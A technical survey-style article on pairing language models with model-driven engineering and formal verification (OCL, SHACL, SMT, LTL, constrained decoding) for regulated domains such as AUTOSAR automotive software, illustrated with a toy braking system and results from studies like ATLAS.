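# Combining language models with model-driven engineering and formal methods in regulated domains

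## Background on models, constraints and verifiers

Some software engineering research combines language models with model-driven engineering and formal methods. A language model drafts an *artifact*, which may be a configuration file, a design model, a program or a structured legal decision. Older, rule-based software limits what the language model can write and checks the output. The research targets regulated fields such as cars, aircraft and law, where whoever produces an artifact must show an outside assessor that it obeys stated rules.

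Engineers can already produce many such artifacts dependably with a conventional generator, a hand-written program that turns a design into files by fixed steps. The same design always yields the same files, so a project can examine the program once and then rely on it. That examination is expensive in a regulated project, which has to justify its reliance on the generator's output (*tool qualification*) and revisit part of that justification when the generator or the standard behind it changes. Conventional generators also need their input in a fixed form. *ATLAS* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes such pipelines as strong on determinism but comparatively weak when requests come in loose natural language or change quickly.

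A language model has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can turn a paragraph of English into a plausible file in seconds, but nothing in how it generates the file guarantees that the file follows any particular rule.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a single character. At each step the network reads the prompt together with the *prefix*, meaning the part of the output generated so far, and computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software then converts the scores into probabilities:

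p(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The parameter τ is the temperature. A low value concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high value spreads it out. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and starts again. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole output. *Large language models in model-driven engineering* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that finding the most probable complete output would require an infeasible exhaustive search, so decoding strategies approximate it. Top-k sampling, for example, considers only the k most probable tokens at each step.

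This calculation includes no rule about the finished file. A model that has just written the name of a port for a brake pedal will probably follow it with a plausible interface name, such as PedalPosition, whether or not the project contains that interface. Plain decoding also never revises a token. Lowering the temperature does not solve this, since it only favours tokens that were already probable, and even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical output between runs. One partial remedy is *constrained decoding*, in which the software blocks tokens that would break a rule before it picks the next one, but this requires somebody to have written the rule down formally.

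### Model-driven engineering

Engineers have been writing down such rules for some 25 years in model-driven engineering, which treats models, rather than code, as the main product of development. An *instance model* describes one particular system in a formal notation, and a *meta-model* defines which kinds of element an instance model may contain and how they may be related. Neither has anything to do with language models. A meta-model for vehicle software might define components and ports, and require every port to belong to one component. An instance model might then contain a component called PedalSensor with a port called PedalOut. It conforms to the meta-model if all its elements are of the defined kinds and are related only in the permitted ways.

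Two formats, Ecore and XSD (XML Schema Definition), recur throughout this literature. Ecore is the meta-model language of the Eclipse Modeling Framework, an open-source toolkit. An Ecore file lists classes, their attributes and the references between them, along with multiplicities such as "exactly one" or "any number". Tools usually store the instances in XMI, an XML format for exchanging models. An XSD specifies which XML elements may appear in a file, how often, in what order and with what type of content. A project can need both descriptions because another tool may reject a file whose elements are in the wrong order, even when that order doesn't matter to the design.

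Engineers use transformations to connect models to one another and to code. A model-to-model transformation reads an instance of one meta-model and builds an instance of another, such as turning a system design into a software design. A model-to-text transformation writes source code or configuration files. Both are ordinary programs that break when a meta-model changes. Car makers maintain many transformations because their tools don't share one meta-model. *LLM-Driven Approach to Modeling Tool Interoperability in Automotive Domain* (2026) describes firms that use commercial tools for SysML, a general notation for systems, alongside Ecore-based tools. It uses a language model to convert instances between meta-models and to merge the meta-models.

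Zhang and colleagues list the older complaints about model-driven engineering: the modelling languages are complex, models cost a lot to maintain, and experts in the subject matter can't easily take part. Language models directly address the last complaint because they can read English, which explains much of the interest in using them.

### AUTOSAR and a small braking system

AUTOSAR (Automotive Open System Architecture) is a partnership of car makers, suppliers and software firms. The name also refers to the standards it publishes for the software in vehicles' control units. The standards are a favourite test case because their formal descriptions are public and very detailed. These descriptions also keep changing. AUTOSAR's *Classic Platform Release Overview* (2025) records release R25-11, dated 27 November 2025, as superseding R24-11.

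In AUTOSAR, software components communicate through ports. A *provide-port* offers data or services, and a *require-port* needs them. A separate element, the port interface, defines what passes through a port. A sender-receiver interface carries data values, and a client-server interface lets one component call an operation in another. Gustafsson's *PortInterface*, part of the documentation for a software library that handles AUTOSAR models, also lists interfaces for switching modes, for parameters and for data that must survive a power cut.

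Engineers exchange all of this as ARXML, AUTOSAR's XML format. A require-port looks like this:

```
<R-PORT-PROTOTYPE>
  <SHORT-NAME>PedalIn</SHORT-NAME>
  <REQUIRED-INTERFACE-TREF DEST="SENDER-RECEIVER-INTERFACE">
    /Interfaces/PedalPosition
  </REQUIRED-INTERFACE-TREF>
</R-PORT-PROTOTYPE>
```

The port refers to its interface by giving a path and the expected kind of interface, and the interface itself may be in another file. An XSD check can confirm that the reference element is present and has the right form, but it does not follow the path. Real artifacts contain many such references inside deeply nested structures. In one batch of test components that Ma and colleagues generated, 60 runs produced 255 ARXML files, with XML elements nested up to 14 levels deep.

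A toy braking system is enough to show the different sorts of rule. It has three components. A pedal sensor sends the pedal position to a controller, and the controller sends a braking force to an actuator that presses the brakes. That makes four ports, two interfaces and two connections, and each component declares a worst-case latency, the longest time it may take to pass a signal on. Four rules apply:

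- **R1.** Every port names exactly one interface.
- **R2.** That interface exists, and its kind fits the port.
- **R3.** The connections form no cycle.
- **R4.** The latencies along the path from pedal to brakes total at most 50 ms.

R1 concerns one port at a time, and a meta-model can state it as a multiplicity. R2 links a port to something elsewhere in the design. R3 and R4 are *global semantic invariants*, rules about meaning that depend on the whole artifact. Suppose the sensor takes 10 ms, the controller 25 and the actuator 12. The total is 47 ms and R4 holds. If another engineer then replaces the controller with one that takes 30 ms, R4 fails at 52 ms, although the new figure may be perfectly reasonable for a controller. R3 behaves in the same way: a new connection that reports the braking force back to the controller may be correctly typed at both ends and still close a loop. (Real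 braking systems often do have feedback, so R3 is stricter than practice. It stands in for the many rules about the shape of a network.)

### Languages for rules and programs that check them

A meta-model can't state everything in that list, so engineers add a *constraint language*. The usual one for design models is OCL, the Object Constraint Language. An OCL checker takes in an instance model, its meta-model and a set of invariants, and returns true or false for each invariant on each element it applies to. Assume that the meta-model gives every port an interface path and an expected kind, and gives every interface its own path and kind. R2 then reads:

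```
context Port
inv R2:
  Interface.allInstances()->exists(i |
    i.path = self.interfacePath and
    i.kind = self.expectedKind)
```

The first line makes the invariant apply to every port, and "self" stands for the port being checked. The expression collects all the interfaces the checker has loaded and is true if at least one has both the path that the port names and the kind that the port expects. A misspelt path makes it false, and so does a client-server interface where the port expects a sender-receiver one. If the checker was not given the file that defines the interfaces, R2 fails even when the design is correct. OCL can also follow links repeatedly and add numbers, so it can express R3 and R4.

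SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, does a similar job for data stored as a graph of nodes and labelled links. A SHACL processor checks the graph against a set of constraints called "shapes" and reports the nodes that violate them. A shape might require that the interface link of a certain port lead to a node of the class sender-receiver interface.

An *SMT solver* tries to determine whether a set of logical formulas over numbers and other data types can all be true together. If they can, it usually gives example values; otherwise it reports that they cannot or that the result is unknown. For R4 with three fixed latencies, addition is enough. A solver is useful when the latencies can vary. For example, if the sensor takes 5 to 10 ms, the controller 20 to 30 ms and the actuator 8 to 12 ms, the solver can search for a total above 50 ms. It can return 10, 30 and 12 ms, which violates R4.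 If it found that no such values exist, R4 would hold for every permitted combination.

The remaining three techniques deal mostly with behaviour and programs. Model checking takes a description of how a system moves from state to state and a property such as "whenever the driver presses the pedal, the actuator eventually responds". *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) defines it by its exhaustive exploration of the system's states. The checker returns either a confirmation that the property holds or a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a violation. Deductive verification takes a program and statements of what must hold before, during and after it runs. It derives logical conditions from them, commonly passes these to an SMT solver, and returns the ones it could not prove. The statements about loops, called invariants, are hard to write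 by hand, and researchers now have language models propose them.

A proof assistant such as Coq or Lean checks every step of a theorem's proof, written in a formal language, and either accepts the proof or reports an error. The checking is mechanical, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025) describes CoqPilot, a plugin that uses language models to propose Coq proofs. When a proof fails, the plugin gives the models Coq's error message and requests another attempt. This is a *repair loop*, a cycle in which a checker's error reports guide the next draft.

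A *validator* is any program that checks a finished artifact against formal constraints. Some validators also produce a *certificate*, a record that another party can re-check without trusting whatever generated the artifact. All validators check against the rule as written, so if someone had entered R4 as 500 ms, every tool above would apply the wrong limit without reporting an error.

### From the 2024 prototype to ATLAS

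Petrovic, Pan and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich made an early attempt to combine these elements for cars in *Synergy of Large Language Model and Model Driven Engineering for Automated Development* (March 2024). An expert typed requirements into a web form in free text. The tool then prompted ChatGPT with this text and a human-made Ecore meta-model of a car with a central computer to request an XMI instance of the meta-model. A second prompt supplied a reference document, such as part of an ISO standard, and requested OCL rules. A conventional checker then tested the instance against each rule. If every rule passed, the tool used a further prompt to turn the instance into code, which the group ran in an emergency-braking scenario in a driving simulator. If any rule failed, the tool stopped and told the user to correct the problems by hand.

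The order of work (text, then model, then check, then code) has stayed in use since. The workflow's reliability is much less clear from the prototype. Petrovic and colleagues illustrate each step with an example but report no success rates, and they call the workflow a proof of concept that needs proper evaluation on large industrial datasets. They based mock requirements on a public document because companies hesitate to release real ones.

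The language model also wrote the OCL rules. One reference text describes an example sensor configuration for automated highway driving, with six cameras, two lidars and five radars. The resulting rule requires a "Feature" to have exactly six cameras. An OCL invariant applies to every element of its class, so read literally, the rule would require six cameras for every feature in the car, including the emergency brake. Other rules in the same set require only that a sensor's range be greater than zero, which almost any instance would satisfy. Passing rules like these is therefore weak evidence of correctness, and a failure may be due to an error in the rule.

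The field grew quickly around this prototype. Zhang and colleagues carried out a mapping study, which counts and classifies published research. They reduced 1,666 search results to 45 studies, then followed citations in both directions and ended with 86. One of these dates from 2022 and 42 from 2025. Most of the 86 studies (62) concern generating models, while only 11 concern validation and seven combine the two. One study deals with building meta-models.

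OpenAI's models appear in 74 studies. In 52 studies the researchers could only send text in and read text out, and in eight they had full access to the model's internals. Constrained decoding needs control over the choice of tokens, so researchers without that control depend on whatever restrictions the provider has built in. A minority of systems output XMI or Ecore, the formats that modelling tools read natively, and 75 of the 86 systems are not part of an existing modelling toolchain.

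Thirty-six studies have no baseline, and only four compare their method with another approach based on language models. Seven involved an industry partner, all in 2025. Zhang and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work and ended their database search in September 2025, so their study lags behind current models and methods. They call their findings on technology a snapshot.

Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 34 studies up to April 2026 from the neighbouring literature on formal models. They found that language models are generally good at writing and repairing syntax but struggle with semantic correctness, which means making the formal model match the meaning of the requirement. Newer models have clearly improved at syntax. In one study they cite, language models turned English plans into state-transition models for a model checker, and GPT-5 performed well on syntax while the older GPT-4o did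 much worse. The studies often add repair loops, intermediate notations and human review because semantic correctness is difficult.

ATLAS, originally called PRISM, combines more of these parts than most of this work does. It starts with a domain meta-model, which for AUTOSAR a program derives from the official machine-readable files. A store attached to the meta-model holds constraints, some taken from the meta-model and others extracted by a language model from written specifications. The system adds an extracted rule to the store only after matching it to elements of the meta-model. Generation then runs in two layers. Layer 1 uses constrained decoding to keep the draft structurally valid during generation, and this is where R1 is enforced. Layer 2 runs SHACL- and SMT-style validators on the completed artifact, which R3 and R4 require. R2 can be handled in either layer. If the interfaces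 already exist, Layer 1 can restrict the port to a list of valid paths; otherwise, Layer 2 must check the reference afterwards. The validators' reports drive a repair loop, and the system keeps them, along with a record of the generation, as evidence for a human reviewer. In AUTOSAR tests by Ma and colleagues, the files conformed to their schema even when a task spanned several of them, and the Layer 2 checks still found system-level defects.

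## Building the domain model and formalising written rules

Every check in ATLAS compares an artifact with the stored meta-model and rules, so these have to exist before generation starts. A mistake in them does more damage than a mistake in one artifact because it affects every artifact the system checks afterwards.

### Merging existing schemas

AUTOSAR publishes its meta-model as an XMI file, along with a separate XSD that defines the XML format. The XMI specifies that a require-port refers to an interface, but not how to write that reference in an XML file. Ma and colleagues therefore merge the two sources, using priority rules where they conflict.

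The merge works on typed graphs. A graph consists of nodes, edges, and two functions that give each edge its source and target. In a meta-model, the nodes are classes and the edges are the relations allowed between them. An instance model is a graph with a map that assigns each node and edge a type in the meta-model. The types of an edge's source and target must be the source and target of the edge's type. Suppose that in the braking system the relation "requires" runs from require-ports to interfaces. An edge of this type from PedalIn to PedalPosition is then well typed, but one from PedalIn to the actuator is not.

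Merging two meta-models A and B takes a third graph, O, which lists what they have in common, and two maps f and g that locate each element of O in A and in B. The merged graph M starts out as A and B side by side. Elements that come from the same element of O then become one:

M = (A ⊎ B) / ~, where f(o) ~ g(o) for every o in O

Mathematicians call this construction a colimit. It keeps everything in A and B, and it identifies only what O says to identify. Suppose the two AUTOSAR files described a require-port like this:

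| | XMI | XSD | Merged meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the type | RequirePort | R-PORT-PROTOTYPE | One type with both names |
| Interfaces per port | Exactly one | None or one | Exactly one |
| Order in the file | Not stated | Short name, then interface | Short name, then interface |

Here O contains the port, the interface and the link between them. The construction joins the names, but it doesn't determine whether the multiplicity is "exactly one" or "none or one". That requires a priority rule, for instance one that takes multiplicities from the XMI and order from the XSD. If multiplicities came from the XSD instead, rule R1 (every port names exactly one interface) would weaken to "at most one", and a port with no interface would conform.

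The merge also depends on the overlap O being correct. Suppose one schema has an "event" that starts a piece of software every 10 ms, and another has an "event" that records a fault. If a program matches the two by name, the merged meta-model contains a single type with both a period and a fault code. A rule that every event must have a period, which is correct for the first schema, then applies to fault records too. The merge can't detect this error because it takes O as given.

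### Building a meta-model from prose

When a domain has no schema, ATLAS can start from text. It splits the documents into passages, and a language model proposes entities and relations from each one. The system then aligns these candidates with existing entities and records which passage each candidate came from.

Alignment, which matches terms in the text to types in the model, is error-prone. In the sentence "Each pedal sensor shall report its position over two independent channels," "pedal sensor" is easy to match to an existing component type, but "channel" could mean a port, a connection or something new. If the system creates a new type, the rules about ports do not apply to channels, so R1 would not require a channel to name an interface. If it treats a channel as a port, the independence requirement may be lost because ports have no attribute for it. A reviewer who follows the recorded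 source back to the sentence can notice either problem.

There is little evidence that this route produces good meta-models. Ma and colleagues tried it on a European regulation about which courts may hear a case, as part of a test of the whole pipeline. Their paper, since revised and retitled *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints*, now treats a domain meta-model as an input to the method, uses a hand-defined data model in the legal experiment, and proposes deriving meta-models from text as future work.

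Most related studies of class models are old. Newcomb and Ochoa describe one by Cámara and colleagues, who asked the February 2023 version of ChatGPT for class diagrams. The diagrams' syntax was generally adequate, but their semantics were weak. Results improved when the researchers started with a small model and added detail step by step. Current language models are far stronger, so the study is weak evidence of how good a first draft would be today. Building a model gradually still seems sensible, since a person can check a small addition more easily than a complete meta-model.

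### From specification text to stored rules

Some rules follow directly from the meta-model, and ATLAS obtains these by deductive extraction. For example, "exactly one interface per port" becomes a SHACL shape with a minimum and maximum count of one. A conventional program can do this the same way every time, and engineers can test that program.

For the rules that a language model extracts from specification text, the revised paper gives the fuller account. Ma and colleagues took chapters 2 to 13 of the Software Component Template, the document that defines components, ports and their behaviour, and annotated them with the relevant classes and enumerations. For each fragment of text, the system adds the matching attributes and permitted values from the meta-model. The language model then fills in a record with these parts:

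- the elements to which the rule applies, and any conditions
- the requirement itself, and any exceptions
- the identifier and location of the source passage, with its original wording
- the classes, attributes or enumerations that the rule seems to concern

One such rule, TPS_SWCT_01519, concerns software that must run periodically. ATLAS links it to three parts of the meta-model: runnable entities (pieces of software that can be started), the internal behaviour that contains them, and the timing events that start them. A task may require a particular runnable entity to start every 10 ms. Because that interval is specific to the task, ATLAS keeps it out of the permanent store. If the language model misread it as 20 ms, the error would affect only one run.

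*Entity linking* connects a record to the meta-model. The linker looks up the names in the record, checks that they refer to the right kind of thing, and checks ownership. For example, a rule about "the latency of a component" links only if the component class has a latency attribute. If a rule uses the term "delay budget" and nothing in the meta-model has that name, the rule is quarantined outside the active store until someone resolves it. In the revised paper, unresolved and ambiguous links also go to a person.

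Quarantining a rule keeps the validators from applying it to the wrong element, but it also leaves a real requirement unenforced. An artifact that violates the rule can pass every active check, so whoever reviews the result should see the list of quarantined rules.

In the ATLAS experiment on AUTOSAR, the system extracted 1,161 constraints and linked 1,045 of them to entities in the meta-model. It compiled constraints into 794 SHACL shapes and 1,005 assertions for an SMT solver. These 1,799 checks outnumber the extracted constraints, so some constraints must have produced more than one check.

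Ma and colleagues call the 90% linking rate "precision". Precision usually means the share of results that somebody has judged correct, but the 90% is only the share of constraints for which the linker found a place in the meta-model. R4, the 50 ms limit on total latency, would still link to the latency attribute if the language model had written 500 instead of 50, or "at least" instead of "at most". The figure is a useful measure of how much of the extracted text has a counterpart in the meta-model, but it doesn't show how many rules have the right meaning.

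The revised paper is more cautious about what extraction achieves. It works with 1,085 constraints and 6,533 associations between constraints and the meta-model, or about six per constraint, and states that extracting a rule does not yet produce a program that checks it. People wrote the checkers with help from language models, consulting the specification to settle what each rule meant. They then tested each checker on boundary cases and on examples that satisfy or violate the rule. The resulting plan has 554 checking rules.

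Only 24 of those 554 rules completed a check on an actual object in the 60 generation runs. The other rules had no matching object in these fairly small components, or lacked context such as files needed to resolve a reference. The successful runs are therefore evidence about only a small part of the formalised specification. Ma and colleagues say that future evaluations should examine the quality of constraint extraction separately.

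### What the compatibility test can detect

Besides linking its rules, ATLAS tests whether they are compatible with the meta-model. A rule r is compatible with a meta-model M if at least one artifact satisfies both:

there is an artifact a such that a ⊨ M and a ⊨ r

(The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies".) Suppose the language model has turned R4 into a limit of 500 ms. The original braking system conforms to the meta-model, and its total of 47 ms is below 500 ms. The check needs only one such artifact, so the wrong rule passes. The rule then accepts the version with the slower controller, whose total is 52 ms, and would accept even slower systems, up to 500 ms.

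Other errors in R4 fare much the same, assuming that the meta-model requires latencies to be zero or more and sets no other limits on them:

| R4 as stored | An artifact that satisfies it | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|
| Total at most 500 ms | 10, 25 and 12 ms | Yes |
| Total at most 5 ms | 1, 2 and 1 ms | Yes |
| Total at least 50 ms | 10, 30 and 12 ms | Yes |
| Each component at most 50 ms | 10, 25 and 12 ms | Yes |
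| Total at most −50 ms | None | No |

A mistake that only loosens a rule always passes the check, because any artifact that meets the correct rule also meets the looser one. A mistake that tightens a rule fails the check only if no artifact can meet the tightened rule. Engineers would notice the 5 ms version because it would reject good designs, but the 500 ms version would produce no error message to alert them.

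The test does catch contradictions, which matter because a repair loop can't satisfy an impossible rule. Rules that are each possible alone can also contradict each other, such as one requiring a total of at most 50 ms and another requiring at least 60 ms. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) describes a system called SAT-LLM that looks for these conflicts. A language model formalises the requirements and an SMT solver tests them together. SAT-LLM identified 80% of the conflicts with no false alarms (a precision of 1.00). This is still only a test of consistency, because two requirements can agree with each other and both be wrong.

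Choosing between a limit of 50 ms and one of 500 ms requires information from outside the formal system. Someone who knows the requirement could provide it by labelling an example system with a total of 52 ms "must fail", since the correct rule rejects that system and the wrong rule accepts it. An example with a total of 600 ms would not distinguish the rules, because both reject it.

### How accurately language models write OCL

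Attarwala, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Fail at OCL Generation?*, used labelled examples of this sort to test generated constraints. Their data consist of 13 class models, from areas such as airports, healthcare and employment, and 115 requirements in English, each with a reference constraint in OCL. For each requirement they built one instance that satisfies it and one that violates it. They counted a generated constraint as correct if it parsed and produced the same results as the reference on both instances. They tested six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran every prompt ten times on each model and evaluated the most frequent valid answer.

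The results depend heavily on navigation depth, which Attarwala and colleagues define as the length of the longest chain of associations in the reference constraint, counted from the class to which the constraint applies.

| Navigation depth | Requirements | Generated constraints | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 360 | 76.9% |
| 1 | 54 | 1,080 | 71.9% |
| 2 | 27 | 486 | 46.7% |
| 3 | 7 | 126 | 6.3% |

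Across all four depths, 1,289 of 2,052 constraints were correct, or 63%. The figure for depth 3 is based on only seven requirements, so the exact percentage means little, but accuracy fell with depth for each of the six models. Accuracy also fell as class models gained more classes and associations, while the number of attributes and operations had no statistically significant effect.

One failure shows what goes wrong. The requirement was that only department managers may work less than five hours on a project. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote:

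```
context WorksOn inv: self.hours < 5 implies
  self.employee.department.manager = self.employee
```

The constraint goes from WorksOn to a person through an association called "employee", which the class model does not have there. The language model used a path that would be natural in a diagram of this kind, and a reviewer who knew OCL but not the diagram might accept the constraint.

Attarwala and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is reasoning about a graph. Similarity between the words in the requirement and the names in the diagram had limited influence on the results. The order in which the prompt listed classes and associations did affect them, although it doesn't change the diagram. Prompts that told the model to build the graph first helped only partly.

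Rules in the braking example quickly reach these depths. The rule "The two ports of a connection use the same interface" takes two steps, from the connection to a port and from the port to its interface. Adding a condition on the data type that the interface carries increases the depth to three. Rules about whole systems, which matter most to an assessor, tend to have long paths.

Two instances can't expose every mistake, so a few constraints that counted as correct may be wrong in other situations. The language models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The low score at depth 3 remained even after a vote across the ten repetitions, because asking the same model again and taking the most common answer does not remove an error that the model makes consistently.

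Older work often used weaker tests. In *Generative AI for OCL Constraint Generation*, Pan, Zolfaghari and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model that a company can run on its own machines, to write OCL. They are from the same Munich university as the 2024 prototype for cars. They collected 276 meta-models and 1,054 constraints from public software projects, but only 52 meta-models and 369 constraints passed a syntax check. For large meta-models, a search step picked the 40 classes, associations and enumerations that seemed closest in meaning to the requirement. This kept the prompt short but could leave out a class in the middle of a long path.

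Pan and colleagues checked the output's syntax and measured its similarity to the reference by converting both texts into vectors and comparing them. The trained model matched GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro on syntax and beat them on similarity. However, similarity is a poor substitute for testing the output's meaning. "At most 50" and "at most 500" set different limits, but the text is nearly the same, so they would probably score as very close.

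### Requirements about behaviour over time

Many requirements describe what must happen over time, which OCL invariants don't express easily. Engineers often write these in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. "Whenever the driver presses the pedal, the brakes eventually respond" becomes:

always (pressed → eventually braking)

A small slip can make such a formula wrong without making it look odd. For example, "eventually (pressed → braking)" holds if there is even one moment when the driver is not pressing the pedal, because an implication is true whenever its first part is false. The formula can therefore hold even if the brakes never work. Yet it is grammatical, and some behaviours satisfy it while others violate it.

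*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) translates English into LTL, using a grammar to restrict the output and a repair step to correct it. The evaluation checks whether each formula is well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial. Of all outputs, 86.2% passed all three checks, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula, so at least 58% passed the checks without being equivalent to the reference. The satisfiability check closely resembles ATLAS's compatibility test, which suggests that passing ATLAS's test is also weak evidence of correctness.

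The baselines did worse, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaching 15.4% and GPT-4o 14.7% when given five examples in the prompt. Both models are now old, and the task was deliberately hard because a translation also had to fit a given context.

Restricting the grammar can even make wrong translations harder to spot. *LTLGuard* (2026) tested Mistral-7B, a small model, which on its own produced valid syntax 10.0% of the time and the correct meaning 7.1% of the time. With a grammar restriction and relevant examples, among other aids, these figures rose to 92.8% and 38.5%. But the share of formulas that were valid but wrong also rose, from about 3% to 54%. A parser would have rejected most of the model's earlier errors, but it would accept most of the later ones, which look like finished requirements.

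Beg and colleagues report higher figures for other tools. Req2Spec, a language-processing tool that predates the current wave of language models, correctly formalised 71% of 222 automotive requirements at Bosch, and an LTL translator that combined language models with human interaction reached up to 94.4% on public datasets. Across the literature, they find short assertions about one point in a program more reliable than complete contracts, which must state everything a piece of code requires and guarantees. The spread from 28% to 94% probably reflects the tasks as much as the tools. A project can't infer the error rate for its own specification from any of these figures.

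Written rules are hard to formalise partly because a sentence may have more than one defensible reading. *LTLGuard* lists ambiguous requirements for which the generated formula differed from the expected one. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a logic about what groups of agents can bring about. A faithful translation may name its propositions differently from the reference, and there is no shared system on which to compare the two formulas. The evaluation therefore uses another language model to judge whether each output that is not an exact match has the same intent. This is reasonable for scoring, but an assessor would have to trust the judging model as well as the translating one.

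### Asking the author to confirm the meaning

The people who wrote a requirement know what they meant, but often can't read OCL or LTL. One remedy is to translate the formal version back into English for them to check. Guta and Kusper (2025), in *LLM-based framework to support the construction of valid formal models*, use a language model only to turn requirements into diagrams in UML, the standard notation for software designs. Fixed rules then turn the diagrams back into sentences, and the tool shows each sentence beside the original requirement.

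The fixed rules are important here because a second language model writing the description might hide the mistake that the author should see. For example, the six-camera rule from the 2024 Munich prototype wrongly covered every "Feature" of the car. A language model with some knowledge of cars could easily describe it as "the highway feature has six cameras", which is what the rule should have said. A fixed template would produce "every feature has exactly six cameras", and the word "every" would reveal the error. The error in R4 would be even easier to spot, because the template would print "500 ms" next to the original "50 ms".

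Guta and Kusper's own example is less encouraging. They tried the tool on a web shop with 32 functional and 15 non-functional requirements. One is "Recalculate totals including tax / shipping". The back-translation describes a cart with nine fields, some of which it lists, and an operation called recalculateTotals that returns nothing. This matches the diagram, but the author can't learn from it whether the new total includes tax, because the diagram names the operation without defining what it does.

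Guta and Kusper conclude that mechanical back-translation is not sufficient, even when the sentences read well, and say that their tool is not yet ready for practical use. The requirement and the description are often at different levels of detail, and people can't easily compare a short idea with a list of fields. The method looks more promising for single constraints than for whole diagrams, since a constraint such as R4 contains one claim that a template can express in one sentence. Descriptions of long OCL expressions would have the same problem as those of whole diagrams.

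*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) takes the more common approach. For each of 15 requirements from a public collection, the language model wrote an LTL formula and explained it in plain language. This takes little effort, and the explanation is likely to be pleasant to read. But because the same model produces both, the explanation may describe the intended formula rather than the one actually written. In that case, an author who approves the explanation has not checked the formula.

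A language model can also compare the formal version directly with the text. *MCeT* (Ahmed, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for sequence diagrams, which show the messages that parts of a system exchange. The evaluation used problems that experienced engineers had found in real diagrams. A language model given the full requirements and the full diagram found about a third of them. *MCeT* also splits the requirements into single statements and the diagram into single messages, and checks each one separately. The separate and overall checks together found 65% of the engineers' problems, and 81% of the problems they reported were genuine. They also found an average of six problems per diagram that the engineers had not reported.

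The direction of the check also affected its accuracy. In a trial on 16 diagrams with GPT-4o-mini, 88% of the reported problems were genuine when the model looked for each requirement, one at a time, in the diagram, but only 40% were when it looked for support in the text for each message, because a message's meaning depends on its context. *MCeT* uses the more reliable check to discard reports from the others that contradict it. A similar check on ATLAS's stored rules could take each sentence of the specification and check whether the constraint expresses all of it. *MCeT* missed about a third of the known problems, so such a check would be useful as a filter for a human reviewer but not as a replacement.

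People can also write down part of the answer before they see the language model's version. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a study by Wu and Lee on properties for timed systems, which recommends that developers list the properties they want before asking a language model for ones they may have missed. This order keeps developers from anchoring on a plausible draft. Engineers can do the same with labelled examples, for instance by specifying for R4 that a total of 50 ms passes and 51 ms fails. Writing these two examples takes a minute, requires no OCL, and rules out every wrong version in the table above.

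Those examples must come from someone other than the translator. If a language model misreads 50 as 500 and then writes both the rule and its tests, the tests will pass despite the error. In their revised paper, Ma and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this risk, since some of the same specifications guide generation and decide acceptance, so both may share one mistaken reading. Independently reviewing more than a thousand extracted constraints is also a substantial job, and Ma and colleagues did not measure the hours people spent preparing the domain, writing checkers or reviewing results.

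## Restricting each token to a grammar or schema

Once the structural rules are formalised, Layer 1 of ATLAS can enforce them by constrained decoding. Constrained decoding changes only the scores the software uses to pick the next token, not the language model or the prompt.

### The masking loop

Before generation, a program compiles the schema or grammar into an *automaton*, a set of states with moves between them. The current state holds everything about the prefix that affects what may come next. The notation δ(s, y) denotes the state that token y leads to from state s, or ⊥ if there is no such move. The output may end only in certain states, called *accepting* states. The compiler removes every state that has no route to an accepting state, so every prefix can still be completed into a valid output.

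Generation then repeats five steps:

1. The software looks up the tokens allowed in the current state, M_t = {y : δ(s_t, y) ≠ ⊥}.
2. The language model computes a score z(y) for every token in its vocabulary.
3. The software sets the score of every token outside M_t to −∞.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the blocked tokens get probability zero, and the allowed ones share the whole probability in their old proportions.
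5. It samples a token y_t, appends it to the prefix and moves to the state s_{t+1} = δ(s_t, y_t).

If p is the model's original probability, the masked probability of an allowed token is:

q(y) = p(y) / Σ_{v in M_t} p(v)

A small automaton is enough to enforce R1, the rule that every port names exactly one interface. Suppose a require-port consists of a short name, an optional description and an interface reference, in that order, and that each tag, name, word or reference is one token.

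| State | What may come next | Fewest tokens to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Opening tag of the port | 4 |
| Port open | Short name | 3 |
| Named | Start of a description, or interface reference | 2 |
| In description | Any word, or end of the description | 3 |
| Described | Interface reference | 2 |
| Interface given | Closing tag of the port | 1 |
| Finished | Nothing (accepting state) | 0 |

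Suppose the model has just named the port PedalIn and gives the closing tag a probability of 0.6, the interface reference 0.3 and a description 0.1. Closing the port now would leave it without an interface, so the mask blocks that token. Dividing the other two probabilities by 0.4 raises them to 0.75 and 0.25. After the interface reference, only the closing tag is allowed, so the model can't add a second interface. Every route to the accepting state passes through exactly one reference, so R1 holds however unreliable the model is.

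*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) did the same with an incremental parser, which reads the grammar and the prefix and returns the allowed tokens. The method could not be used with OpenAI's models at the time, but *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's service now includes masking.

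### Nested elements and the size of the automaton

XML elements can contain other elements, and their closing tags must come in the reverse order of the opening ones. An automaton with only a fixed number of states can't track nesting of unlimited depth, but a *pushdown automaton* can because it also has a stack. It puts each opening tag on top of the stack and allows a closing tag only if the tag matches the top entry, which the automaton then removes.

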